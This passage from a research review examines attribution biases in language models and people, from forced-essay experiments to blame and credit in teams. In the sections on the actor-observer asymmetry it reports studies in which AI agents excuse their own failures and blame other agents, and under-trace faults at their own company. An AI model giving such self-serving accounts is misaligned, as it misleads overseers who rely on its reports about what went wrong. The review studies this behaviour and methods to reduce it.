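Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other groups had trained. They conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases and that instruction tuning mostly adjusts how they appear.

The difference between the groups was modest, however, and individual scores were noisy. With the same pretraining and instruction data, OLMo's score for preferring the status quo was −0.53, −0.44 or 0.27, depending on the random seed. The two main models also differ in size and architecture, so the result doesn't show that the text caused the biases. The experiment didn't test training on human ratings, since both sets of post-training data consisted of example responses.

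More importantly for the question of motives, the study can't show where a model's correspondence bias would come from, because it found almost none. Correspondence bias was one of the 32, but its average score was between −0.01 and 0.03 in all four combinations. The models were small and may have missed the difference between the paired questions rather than judged both situations fairly.

*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) studies an attribution bias. People tend to call a harmful side effect intentional and a helpful one unintentional, even if the person responsible cared equally little about both. In one of the study's 80 scenarios, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The models rated how intentional each side effect was on a scale from 0 to 10,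 and the researchers subtracted the average rating for helpful effects from the average for harmful ones.

| Model | Gap before post-training | Gap after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

In an earlier study, 22 people rated some of the same scenarios, and their ratings showed a gap of 3.15. Raimondi and colleagues were surprised to find so little bias before post-training, because human text presumably contains plenty of it. They suggest that pretraining captures the pattern without forcing the model to judge consistently, and that post-training then brings it out. Alternatively, the pretrained models may have been bad at the task. Their average ratings were all between 3.5 and 5.6, for both harmful and helpful effects, and a model that picked numbers almost at random would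 also show no gap.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, also point to post-training. In moral dilemmas, the models they tested favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did, and most tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without finetuning and concluded that both biases probably come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. The human participants did not show the tendency to say "no", so copying people's judgements does not easily explain it.

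These results are compatible if pretraining determines much of a model's pattern of biases and post-training determines how strongly each one shows. Itzhak and Raimondi propose roughly this, but it is hard to test because a bias that never appears in a pretrained model's answers looks the same as no bias.

Post-training also changes how well a model imitates people. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of models, each made up of a pretrained model and its post-trained counterpart. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in games with several rounds, such as bargaining over money, and the pretrained model was more accurate in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In games with a single round, however, the post-trained model was more accurate about four times as often as the pretrained one. Post-trained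 models also better predicted choices between lotteries.

Shapira and colleagues explain that post-training rewards answers people approve of, which pushes a model's predictions towards how people ought to act. Those predictions work well enough for simple choices, but less well over several rounds, when people bluff, hold grudges and retaliate. A developer who wants to infer preferences from forward predictions may therefore do better with a pretrained model, even though that model may give useless answers when asked directly what someone wants.

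## Do language models blame character where circumstances explain the act?

To test for correspondence bias, an experimenter needs an act with a known situational cause. Orders work well because everyone can see them. If a judge knows that a writer was following orders and still infers that the writer agreed with them, the experimenter can ask whether that inference was reasonable given the orders.

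### Judging people who had no choice

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba. They said that another student had written it in a political science exam, and they printed the exam question above it. Depending on the version of the question, the writer had to defend Castro's Cuba, had to criticise it, or could choose a side. When the question assigned a side, the essay took that side. The essay contained a few familiar arguments, some spelling mistakes and some crossings-out.

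The students then guessed how much the writer really agreed with ten statements about Castro and Cuba. Total scores could range from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him).

| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| The exam question set the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

Assigning the essay only halved the gap. The gap in the second row would have been close to zero if the students had treated an assigned essay as worthless evidence of the writer's views. Most of the students disliked Castro (their own scores averaged 32), yet they thought a writer who had been told to defend him was fairly sympathetic to him.

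Students in the group that averaged 44.1 disagreed widely. The variance of their guesses was 148, compared with 18 or less in the other three groups. Jones and Harris suggest that some students went by what the essay said, while others almost ignored it because of the instruction.

They also worried that some students had overlooked the instruction or not believed it, so they ran a second experiment with 97 students. This time the essay was the opening statement for a college debate, where people often defend views they don't hold. Students who read an assigned speech for Castro clearly noticed the assignment, rating the debater's freedom to choose at 2.08 on average, on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. But the assignment again only halved the gap, from 34.8 to 17.6. Having some students first write an assigned speech of their own made no systematic difference.

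Perhaps the students thought that only a sympathiser could come up with good arguments for Castro. In a third experiment, about 120 students heard a recorded speech for or against racial segregation, and also heard the experimenter give the speaker a list of ready-made arguments. The speech still strongly affected what they thought the speaker believed. The effect is easy to repeat with other topics. For more than 20 years, students at Carleton College have rated assigned essays about school vouchers, and they too tend to think the writers believe what they were told to write.

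Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz (1977) found a similar bias in judgments of ability in *Social Roles, Social Control, and Biases in Social-Perception Processes*. They randomly assigned students to be questioners or contestants in a quiz. The questioners made up hard questions from their own general knowledge, so they could avoid subjects they knew nothing about. Contestants and onlookers still rated the questioners as more knowledgeable than the contestants.

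### When is the inference sound?

In *Reconsidering the 'bias' in 'the correspondence bias'*, Walker, Smith and Vul argue that psychologists have held the students in these essay experiments to the wrong standard. You can't tell whether a light bulb works during a power cut, because no bulb would light, but some people don't comply with an instruction. When a psychologist told university students in 1980 to write in favour of a controversial school policy, only about 67% did so. Someone who hates Castro enough may refuse to defend him, so an essay defending him is some evidence that the writer doesn't hate him that much.

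Bayes' rule gives the strength of this evidence. Suppose that the writer is equally likely to support or oppose Castro before anyone reads the essay. Then

P(supporter | essay) = P(essay | supporter) ÷ [P(essay | supporter) + P(essay | opponent)]

Suppose also that supporters told to defend Castro write a convincing essay with probability 0.95, and opponents do so with probability 0.85. After reading a convincing essay, a sound judge raises the probability that the writer is a supporter from 50% to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85), or about 53%. A judge who answers 70% has made an error, because that answer would be right only if opponents wrote convincing essays about 41% of the time.

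So the dispute depends on how often opponents do as they are told. Walker and colleagues use a model in which a person writes the essay with probability a, where

log(a ÷ (1 − a)) = s + d

Here s is the strength of the situation and d is the person's disposition. Positive values favour writing the essay and negative values discourage it. For an assigned essay they set s at 2, so a neutral person (d = 0) complies 88% of the time. They assume that dispositions vary widely, with a standard deviation of 2.5. In a simplified version of their model with one supporter and one opponent, each a standard deviation from neutral, the supporter writes the essay 99% of the time and the opponent 38%.

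| Assumption | Supporter writes the essay | Opponent writes the essay | Sound answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost everyone complies | 0.95 | 0.85 | 53% |
| All supporters comply, and opponents comply at the 1980 rate | 1.00 | 0.67 | 60% |
| Walker and colleagues' settings, simplified | 0.99 | 0.38 | 72% |

An answer of 70% is a serious error in the first row but only slightly too cautious in the last. The last row is implausible for an exam, though, because it implies that most of Castro's opponents would defy the question and lose the marks. The middle row may be more realistic, but not all the students in 1980 opposed the policy, so the rate among opponents could have been lower than 67%.

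To support their view, Walker and colleagues also cite a 1995 study by Morris and Larrick, who repeated the Castro experiment and asked participants how likely supporters and opponents were to write such an essay. The participants' conclusions about the writer were consistent with their own estimates. On average they expected 85% of people to comply, more than the 67% who did so in 1980, so if anything they overestimated the power of an instruction.

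Readers also respond to details in ways that a simple habit of blaming character would not explain. In a 1971 experiment by Jones and others, people read essays about legalising marijuana. When the writer had been told to argue for legalisation and did so weakly, readers concluded that the writer was against it. People read a lukewarm letter of recommendation the same way, and the model predicts this inference. In a 1982 experiment by Quattrone, readers already knew that the writer agreed with the essay, yet they still inferred that the experimenter had pressed for that position, so they attributed more influence to the situation than seemed necessary.

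Walker and colleagues concede some of their argument's limits. They showed that sound reasoning produces the same pattern as the classic results, but they did not try to fit the exact ratings, because the original studies did not record what readers assumed. The pattern could also arise if people wrongly think that everyone obeys instructions and then fail to conclude that the essay is uninformative. Their model also doesn't cover the quiz experiment, which involves two people at once. Refusals don't help explain that result, since nobody refused to play, and almost anyone can think of ten facts that a stranger doesn't know.

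People in these experiments therefore shifted their judgments in a sensible direction, but probably too far in at least some of the experiments. How far people shift them also varies between cultures.

### What a test of a model has to measure

A test that checks only whether a model leans towards the essay's position would find fault with a perfect reasoner, who also leans that way by three points. The test has to measure how far the model moves. One way is to borrow Morris and Larrick's method and ask the model four things in separate conversations:

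- how likely a typical writer is to support Castro
- how likely a supporter is to write this essay when told to
- how likely an opponent is to write it when told to
- how likely this writer, who was told to write it, is to support Castro

The first three answers determine what the fourth should be. Log odds (the natural logarithm of the probability of support divided by the probability of opposition) are a convenient unit because they are zero at even odds and Bayes' rule updates them by addition. If a model answers 50%, 0.95 and 0.85 to the first three, its log odds should rise by 0.11. If it then answers 70%, they have risen by 0.85, nearly eight times as much as they should.

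This comparison reveals errors of reasoning but not false assumptions about people. If a model's estimate of how often opponents obey such instructions is close to zero, it might apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still classify every writer who obeyed as a believer. Researchers would need to know how many opponents actually comply to detect that mistake.

The same method can reveal the opposite error. A model may have learned that an assigned essay is no evidence of its writer's views, in which case it will always answer 50%. That is almost right for a convincing essay but quite wrong for a weak one. If supporters write a weak essay 10% of the time and opponents 30%, the correct answer for a weak essay is 25%.

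Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind on a current language model, or a direct repeat of either the forced-essay or the quiz experiment. The available studies of models and attribution measure other things.

### Comparing actors with observers

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases. They wrote a pair of question templates for each bias and had GPT-4o fill in the details for 200 decisions that managers might face. With five versions of each decision, this made 1,000 tests per bias. The biases included correspondence bias, which they call the "fundamental attribution error".

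Each test for this bias describes a controversial action twice. In one version the model is told that it performed the action, and in the other that it watched someone else do so. Both times it uses a seven-point scale to choose between the same two explanations, one about character and one about circumstances. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is highest when the model attributes its own action to circumstances and the other person's to character.

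GPT-4o scored 0.18, compared with 0.60 for anchoring and 0.48 for the framing effect, in which the wording of a question changes the answer. Under the formula that Malberg and colleagues use for most of their tests, a model that picks 5 instead of 4 on the scale scores 0.2. GPT-4o's average is therefore about equal to the score for a one-point shift near the middle of the scale.

This result is evidence that GPT-4o explained the same action a little differently depending on whose it was. That is the actor-observer asymmetry, and either it or correspondence bias can occur without the other. A model that always blames character, both its own and other people's, even when circumstances fully explain the action, would score zero because its answers don't change with its role. A model that judges every case correctly would also score zero. A positive score is ambiguous too, because the model may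 be too hard on other people, too easy on itself, or both. The test does not establish what caused the action, so there is no correct answer to compare the model's answers with.

The near-zero scores that Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky found for small models call for the same caution. Their questions seem to come from this set of tests, since their anchoring question has the same form. If they do, the scores show that the models treated actors and observers alike, but not whether the models blamed character too much.

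### Overlooking what people are trying to do

In *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics*, Salemi, Krishnan and Purohit (2026) found what looks like the reverse of correspondence bias. They gave three small open models (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma) social media posts written during natural disasters. The models had to decide whether the writer was seeking or offering help in one task, and sort posts by theme, such as damage to infrastructure or donations and volunteering, in the other.

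In one post from a Californian wildfire, the writer asks whether anyone has horses that need shelter and gives a link. When the researchers told Llama 3 to think step by step, it picked out the words about needing shelter and answered that the writer wanted help. They then had it describe the writer's goal and gave it that description as a hint. This time it correctly answered that the writer was offering help by passing on the link.

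The researchers used this method for the whole help task. For the theme task, the hint was a summary of the post, meant to draw attention to the context. They scored the answers with macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 100 and gives every category equal weight.

| Task and event | Model | Step by step | With the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help, Lilac fire | Llama 3 | 80.8 | 88.7 |
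| Help, Lilac fire | Mistral | 77.6 | 81.8 |
| Help, Thomas fire | Llama 3 | 82.5 | 86.2 |
| Help, Thomas fire | Mistral | 79.4 | 87.4 |
| Theme, Alberta floods | Llama 3 | 74.0 | 79.3 |
| Theme, Alberta floods | Mistral | 81.0 | 82.8 |
| Theme, Colorado floods | Llama 3 | 79.4 | 83.2 |
| Theme, Colorado floods | Mistral | 83.6 | 84.8 |

Gemma improved on the English posts too. Results for posts in Spanish, Italian and Haitian Creole were less consistent. Simply telling a model to remove bias from its answer did not reliably help, and on the Lilac fire it lowered Mistral's score from 77.6 to 74.0.

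Salemi and colleagues use the term "social-attribution bias" when a model relies too much or too little on either the person's goals or the situation. They also asked the models whether personal or situational causes matter more for telling whether someone seeks or offers help, and all three underrated the personal causes.

However, they infer the bias from wrong labels, and a model can get a label wrong for many reasons. Llama 3 may have misread the post about horses because "need" usually appears in requests. A goal is also not a character trait. A reader can recognise from one message that the writer wants to help horse owners without concluding that the writer is a kind person. So a model could neglect goals in this task and still be quick to blame people's character in another.

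Perhaps more usefully, the study found that the models often failed to use the writer's goal unprompted, even though they could usually state it when asked. Human reviewers judged 98% of the hints faithful to the posts. Asking a model to list the pressures on someone before it judges them might similarly reduce correspondence bias, although this study did not test that.

### Blaming people who were under pressure

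Judgements of blame are closer to the forced essay, because a fair judge has to allow for orders and threats. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Yu, Kong and colleagues tested 32 models on 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame. Some questions used scenarios adapted from psychology experiments, and others used real disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

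In one scenario, a general orders an artillery strike during an exercise and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning inside one of them. The platoon leader knows, and orders a soldier to hit that building. The soldier also knows, and obeys. The models rated the blame each of the three deserved as "no", "low", "medium" or "high".

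Yu and colleagues compared the models' answers with those of two psychology experts, using only the questions on which the experts agreed. The best model, Grok-4.3, matched their answers 58% of the time. Its rankings of the people within a scenario had an average correlation of 0.63 with the experts' rankings. Among the 23 open models, larger ones tended to agree with the experts more.

These figures do not show whether models blame people too much. A model that is too harsh on the soldier loses as many points as one that is too lenient. The experts' answers are also the standard, so a model would lose no points for sharing their biases. A further comparison in Yu's data, between people who acted under pressure and people who acted freely, could answer the question. If models rated the first group more harshly than the experts did, but not the second, they would be giving too little weight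 to circumstances.

The study also looked inside five small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, for five factors that psychologists think affect blame: whether the person acted on purpose, acted freely, could have foreseen the harm, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it. Acting freely, which the study calls voluntariness, is the factor that orders and other pressures reduce.

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Yu and colleagues took the hidden state from just before the model gave its rating and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read each factor from it. For purpose and duty, the probes were close to 90% accurate in the three larger models, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy for voluntariness varied more from model to model.

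A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the hidden states. Each probe defines a direction, v, along which the evidence for its factor grows. They replaced the hidden state h with

h + ηαv

where α is the size of the change and η is 1 to strengthen the factor or −1 to weaken it. If the model uses voluntariness as people do, strengthening it should raise blame and weakening it should lower blame. To count as a success, the change had to work in the expected direction on significantly more than half of the questions, and had to do better than changes in a random direction and in a direction from a probe trained on scrambled labels.

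Five models, five factors and two kinds of judgement gave 50 combinations to test at each depth. The method worked best about 60% of the way through the layers, where it succeeded for 33 of the 50. At that depth, it succeeded for purpose and duty in every model, for both responsibility and blame. It also succeeded for voluntariness in every model at some of the middle layers, but less consistently.

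So these models represent whether a person acted freely, and that representation can change how much they blame the person. This counts against the idea that they ignore circumstances altogether, but it doesn't settle whether they give circumstances enough weight, which is the issue in correspondence bias. Judging blame is also different from judging character. Someone can excuse the soldier because he was following an order and still conclude that he is callous.

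### Famous experiments in the training data

If a current model were given the Castro essay, its answer would be hard to interpret, because textbooks and course websites have described the experiment for decades. Carleton College's *Jones & Harris (1967)*, for example, gives the procedure and all four average ratings. A model that recognises the experiment might appear biased because it gives a typical participant's rating, near 44, or unbiased because it points out, as a psychology student would, that the essay was assigned. Neither answer would show how it judges someone it has never read about.

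Mistakes in these descriptions can reveal where a model learned about the experiment. Carleton College describes the essay as work for a creative writing course, but the original experimenters presented it as an exam answer in political science. If a model mentions the creative writing course without being told about it, it probably learned about the experiment from a summary.

Memorised experiments can also hide a lack of understanding. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), the psychologist Tomer Ullman altered a well-known type of story in which a bag has a misleading label. GPT-3.5 could predict that a person who reads the label would be wrong about the contents. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still predicted that the person would believe the label. The same change would also test newer models.

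New scenarios avoid part of the problem. Yu and colleagues kept the structure of classic scenarios but varied the details and wording, and chose names and genders at random. Malberg's templates work in a similar way. But a capable model may still recognise the forced-essay scenario even when the topic is school vouchers, so it is better to change the facts that determine the right answer.

For example, a company might tell its staff to write in favour of moving to a new office. In one version, 95% of the move's supporters and 85% of its opponents write a convincing case. In another, the figures are 95% and 40%. If half the staff support the move, the probability that the writer of a convincing case supports it is 53% in the first version and 70% in the second, so a model that repeats a memorised answer will get at least one of them wrong. The quiz can also be varied by having the questioner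 read the questions out of a book, so that they are no evidence of what the questioner knows.

Exact percentages turn the task into arithmetic, which current models do well, and real stories rarely include them. A better test would use essays by real people, written too recently to appear in the training data. Researchers could record each person's opinion in private, randomly assign a side to argue, and note who refused. They would then show a model the essays, explain that the writers had no choice of side, and ask what each writer really thought. They could compare its answers with the recorded opinions and count how often it mistook an opponent of the assigned position for a supporter.

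## Do models explain success, failure and mistakes differently depending on whose they are?

A judge can read each situation correctly and still be unfair by explaining the same result differently for different people. For example, they might attribute one student's exam mark to talent and another student's identical mark to luck. This bias is easier to test for than correspondence bias because researchers can change only the person in the story and don't need to know the true cause of the result.

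### Four causes of an outcome

In 1958 the psychologist Fritz Heider divided the causes people give for events into internal ones, which lie in the person, and external ones, which lie in the surroundings. Bernard Weiner later applied this division to success and failure and proposed that people mostly cite four causes. *Talent or Luck?* (Raj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) used this scheme to test language models, and the examples below are adapted from it.

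| Cause | Type | Why she won the maths competition | Why she failed to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Internal | She has a gift for maths | She struggles with the concepts |
| Effort | Internal | She practised for months | She didn't practise enough |
| Task difficulty | External | The questions were easy | The questions were unusually hard |
| Luck | External | She had just revised those topics | None of her topics came up |

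Internal attributions are not always dispositional. Ability is a lasting trait, but effort can change from one exam to the next, so someone who explains a failure with "she didn't practise" is saying little about what she is like in general. An internal explanation is also praise after a success but criticism after a failure.

### The same result under different names

Raj and colleagues had GPT-4o write 400 short statements, half about successes and half about failures. They covered ten areas: education, sports, healthcare, the workplace, art and leisure, technology, media, economics, law and policy, and the environment. The researchers then filled in a name and a group, so that the same statement could be about Wei, who is Chinese, or James, who is British. The groups were 15 nationalities, six races and six religions, each with men's and women's names. A model chose between four explanations,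 one for each cause, and the researchers recorded the probability, p, that it gave to each:

d = (p(effort) + p(ability)) − (p(difficulty) + p(luck))

A model that gives effort 0.5, ability 0.2, difficulty 0.2 and luck 0.1 scores 0.4, a clear lean towards internal causes.

The three models favoured different explanations. Aya Expanse, the smallest with 8 billion parameters, mostly cited difficulty and luck, and cited ability least. Qwen (32 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion) cited effort most and difficulty least. Since these models come from different developers, Raj and colleagues also compared Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and found that larger models again cited internal causes more. The smallest Llama gave more external explanations for failure than for success, and the largest did the reverse. The largest model's result appears to conflict with the paper's general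 statement that models credit people for success and blame circumstances for failure.

Some of the failures already imply a lack of effort. For example, one person misses several classes before a test, and another forgets to hand in an essay. A model that attributes these failures to a lack of effort may just be inferring it from the details given.

Comparisons between groups avoid this problem, because every group gets the same statements. The largest gaps were between men and women. Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women received more internal explanations than men from the same groups, while White and Black men received mostly external ones. Models often gave internal explanations for the failures of Russian, French, German, Japanese and Korean people. Raj and colleagues conclude that marginalised groups get less credit for success and more blame for failure. These results fit that conclusion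 only loosely, since French and German people are not obviously marginalised.

The statistical tests don't show whether the models treat groups differently. The researchers calculated a score for each combination of group, area and outcome, and tested whether it differed from zero. After a correction for the number of tests, 78% to 89% of the scores differed significantly, depending on the model and the kind of group. But a model that scored 0.4 for every group would pass all of these tests. Small gaps between groups could also come from wording. When the researchers changed "a British" to "who is British", and did the same for other nationalities, Llama 3.3 gave the same explanation in 80% to 99% of cases.

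The score also adds effort and ability together, so a model that credited men's success to talent and women's to hard work would score the same for both. An employer might still draw different conclusions about the men and the women from those explanations.

In a second version of the test, two people both succeed or both fail at the same task, and the model explains each result separately. The researchers measured how the second person's presence changed the explanation for the first:

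Δd = d(alone) − d(paired)

A positive value means that the explanation was less internal when another person had the same outcome. All three models blamed people more for a failure when someone else had also failed, which is odd because a second failure makes it more likely that the task was hard. When someone else had also succeeded, Aya and Llama gave people more personal credit for a success, and Qwen gave less.

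Qwen gave White people more personal credit for success than East Asian people, but also more personal blame for failure, so its answers about race are hard to describe as favouritism. The results for religion were also inconsistent. Qwen and Llama tended to favour Sikhs and Buddhists when explaining success in pairs, but these groups did worse than others in workplace comparisons between men and women.

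In a third version, an onlooker gives an opinion, such as that the winner was lucky. Stating the onlooker's race, nationality or religion changed the models' explanations further, though which models changed most depends on which of the study's two measures is used. Raj and colleagues call this the actor-observer setting, but it does not test the actor-observer asymmetry, because the model never explains its own actions.

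### Its own mistake and someone else's

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the asymmetry directly in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*. They had GPT-5.1 write 200 records of work that went wrong for no clear reason. In one, an AI agent asks another to "clean up" some code. The second agent deletes functions it thinks are unused, which is a fair reading of the request but probably not what the first agent wanted. One could blame the vague request or the second agent's failure to ask what it meant.

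The model under test read each record twice, once with a prompt that presented the work as its own and once with a prompt that presented it as another agent's work for it to review. Both times it had to choose between an internal cause (the agent that did the work) and an external one. A human had given the instructions in half the records, and an AI agent in the other half. The figures are percentages of the records in each half.

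| Instructions from | Model | Excuses itself, blames the other agent | Blames itself, excuses the other agent | Internal cause both times | External cause both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 94 | 0 |
| Human | GPT-5 | 22 | 1 | 72 | 5 |
| Human | GPT-5-mini | 17 | 1 | 79 | 3 |
| Human | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 2 | 83 | 2 |
| Human | Qwen3-4B | 29 | 4 | 51 | 16 |
| Human | QwQ-32B | 18 | 3 | 74 | 5 |
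| AI agent | GPT-5.1 | 23 | 3 | 42 | 32 |
| AI agent | GPT-5 | 23 | 10 | 33 | 34 |
| AI agent | GPT-5-mini | 23 | 5 | 32 | 40 |
| AI agent | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31 | 8 | 31 | 30 |
| AI agent | Qwen3-4B | 29 | 3 | 32 | 36 |
| AI agent | QwQ-32B | 25 | 4 | 28 | 43 |

The first column of figures is larger than the second in every row. The two would be about equal if the models had changed their answers at random, so the models tended to excuse themselves.

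When a human gave the instructions, GPT-5.1 showed almost none of the asymmetry, but it blamed the agent 94% of the time in both roles, which left little room for a difference. When the instructions came from another AI, that figure fell to 42%, and GPT-5.1 excused itself as often as GPT-5 did. Li and colleagues do not settle why the 94% figure was so high. One possibility is that post-training teaches models to accept blame when a user is disappointed.

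However, the two prompts differ in the model's role as well as in whose work it was. A reviewer's job is to find faults, so a model may blame the other agent because it was asked to review. Giving the model the role of a bystander, or having it formally review its own work, would separate the two influences.

*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) found a similar pattern with a different cause. Six agents in a simulated supply chain handled an order in turn, and a fault entered at one of the steps. When each agent belonged to a different company, GPT-4.1 mini correctly traced 37.2% of faults that began at another company, but only 6.1% of those that began at its own. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 63.8% and 18.5%.

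The agents' apparent protection of their employers may reflect their position in the workflow. An agent at the faulty step finds the fault in material it has just received, so it tends to blame an earlier step. When Arslan put all six agents in one company, accuracy still varied in nearly the same way with where the fault had entered. Position does not explain the result of Li's experiment, where both roles read the same record.

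### Training the asymmetry away

To train the asymmetry out of a model, Li and colleagues needed failures with a known cause. They used questions that a model answers from financial reports or database tables retrieved by another program. A failure had an external cause if the retrieved material lacked the necessary facts, and an internal cause if the material contained them.

GPT-5.1 then wrote examples of reasoning in three steps: the first reaction of a defensive worker or harsh reviewer, a check of that reaction against the evidence, and a verdict that had to be the same for both roles. Qwen3-4B was trained on these examples and then with reinforcement learning, which rewarded following the format, naming the right cause and answering the question correctly.

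| Qwen3-4B | Right cause, financial | Classic asymmetry, financial | Right cause, database | Classic asymmetry, database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted in both roles | 50.0% | 22.7% | 35.4% | 22.2% |
| Prompted to use the three steps | 57.6% | 14.1% | 45.8% | 15.6% |
| Trained | 71.2% | 5.4% | 61.4% | 10.2% |

Training on the financial questions also reduced the classic asymmetry between AI agents on the ambiguous records, to 11%. But the trained model's verdict still changed with its role in 12.4% of the financial cases and 21.9% of the database cases. Fewer than half of those changes were in the classic direction, so the training removed more of the directional bias than of the inconsistency.

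### Is the asymmetry stronger in models than in people?

People may hardly have the actor-observer asymmetry. In 2006 the psychologist Bertram Malle combined 173 studies of it. *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, by Malle, Knobe and Nelson, reports that the average gap was between −0.015 and 0.095 standard deviations, and that correcting for unpublished results reduced it to zero. Textbooks had called the effect pervasive, and psychologists had cited the same few favourable studies for decades.

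The average combines two opposite effects. Actors attributed negative events to circumstances more than observers did, but attributed positive events to circumstances less. The gap was also larger, at 0.32, in 20 studies that let people explain behaviour in their own words.

Malle and colleagues therefore used free explanations in six new studies, but still did not find the classic asymmetry. They argue that dividing causes into person and situation misses how people explain deliberate acts. Someone explaining why Kim didn't vote can give Kim's own reason (no candidate seemed trustworthy) or a background factor (Kim is lazy). Actors mention their reasons more often than observers do, and background factors less often.

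The gaps in Li's results look larger than the human average. With instructions from another AI, GPT-5.1 chose an external cause for 55% of its own failures and 35% of the other agent's. A standard formula for comparing two proportions puts this on roughly the same scale as Malle's figures:

h = 2 arcsin √0.55 − 2 arcsin √0.35 ≈ 0.40

The other rows range from 0.25 to 0.60. But Li's records contain only failures, all of them invented. Malle found the asymmetry in people under both conditions, so an average over all human studies is the wrong comparison. The models may be no more biased than people would be on the same records.

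If models are more biased than people, their training text could be responsible in two ways. It may contain more excuses than everyday judgement does. It also includes textbooks that present the actor-observer asymmetry as fact, from which models may have learned what actors and observers are supposed to say. In that case, they would be imitating a mistaken theory about people, and would exaggerate the asymmetry when predicting how real people explain themselves.

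Testing models on successes would help tell these possibilities apart. If models learned the pattern from people's own explanations, it should reverse for successes, as it does in people. If they learned the textbook rule, they should attribute even their own successes to circumstances.

### Blame and credit in a team

When people work together, a judge also has to decide how responsible each of them is for the result. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues tested this in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, using an imaginary game show in which two contestants try to lift a box. Each contestant has a strength, and effort is the percentage of it they use. A contestant's force is strength times effort, and the lift succeeds if their combined force at least equals the box's weight. Strength corresponds to ability and weight to task difficulty,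 while luck plays no part.

Suppose one contestant has a strength of 4 and tries as hard as possible, while the other has a strength of 8 and tries half as hard. Both produce a force of 4. People gave the weaker contestant more credit for a success and the stronger one more blame for a failure. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 treated the two about equally. When both contestants tried equally hard, people blamed them about equally, but the models blamed the weaker one more.

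People also seem to consider what each contestant could have done. Suppose the box weighs 5 and both contestants have a strength of 5, but A makes a 20% effort and B a 60% effort. Their combined force is 1 + 3 = 4, which is too little to lift the box. They would have lifted it if A had raised their effort to at least 40%, or if B had raised theirs to at least 80%. For each contestant, Xiang and colleagues calculate the share of higher effort levels, in steps of one percentage point, that would have changed the result. It is 61 out of 80 for A (76%) and 21 out of 40 for B (53%), so A had more ways to prevent the failure.

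Across 55 scenarios, a formula that combined actual effort with these possibilities correlated at 0.92 with people's blame ratings and 0.90 with their credit ratings. A simpler rule based only on force fitted the models' blame ratings better than this formula did.

| Model | Blame: correlation with force rule | Blame: correlation with people | Credit: correlation with force rule | Credit: correlation with people |
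|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.35 | −0.11 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The models also handed out bonuses by force, while people rewarded effort.

*Actual or counterfactual?* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues) extended the test of blame and credit to ten models from three companies. Larger models agreed more with people about failures, but a rule based on force still best explained most models' answers. The evidence is weaker for successes, where the rules make similar predictions. For example, GPT-4o's ratings of credit correlated at 0.72 with a rule based on what both contestants could have done and at 0.58 with the force rule. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave more blame to whoever contributed more force, perhaps because it confused blame with contribution to the result.

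Judging by force is a reasonable way to answer the question of who contributed what. Xiang and colleagues suggest that people care about effort because it signals a willingness to cooperate, and that online text may emphasise results instead. They also suggest that the models may have been poor at reasoning about what could have happened. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and current models would do the arithmetic easily, so that second explanation may no longer apply.

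Effort is also evidence of what someone wants. A weak contestant who tries as hard as possible probably cares more about lifting the box than a strong one who barely tries. A model based only on force would not capture this difference.

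## Do models credit people with better motives than human observers do?

An observer can approve of an act and still distrust the motive. For example, an employee who reports a colleague's fraud may be acting out of duty, a desire for revenge, or both. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) tested whether models share people's suspicions about whistleblowers' motives.

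### A doctor who reports a colleague

Their story comes from an earlier study by Brotzeller and colleagues. Dr Schmitt bills a health insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either keeps quiet or tells the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper.

Two groups, of 125 and 742 people, had rated how far they agreed with 12 statements about what Bauer wanted, on a scale from 1 to 6. Three statements covered each of four motives: duty ("to do the right thing"), helping others, self-interest, and hostility ("to humiliate others"). People also rated Bauer on 16 character traits, such as honesty and loyalty.

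Wu and Dreher collected 200 sets of ratings per version of the story from each of five models. They prompted the models to answer as members of the German public with a given age and gender. The study therefore measures how well models imitate people, and a model might judge Bauer differently when it answers as an assistant.

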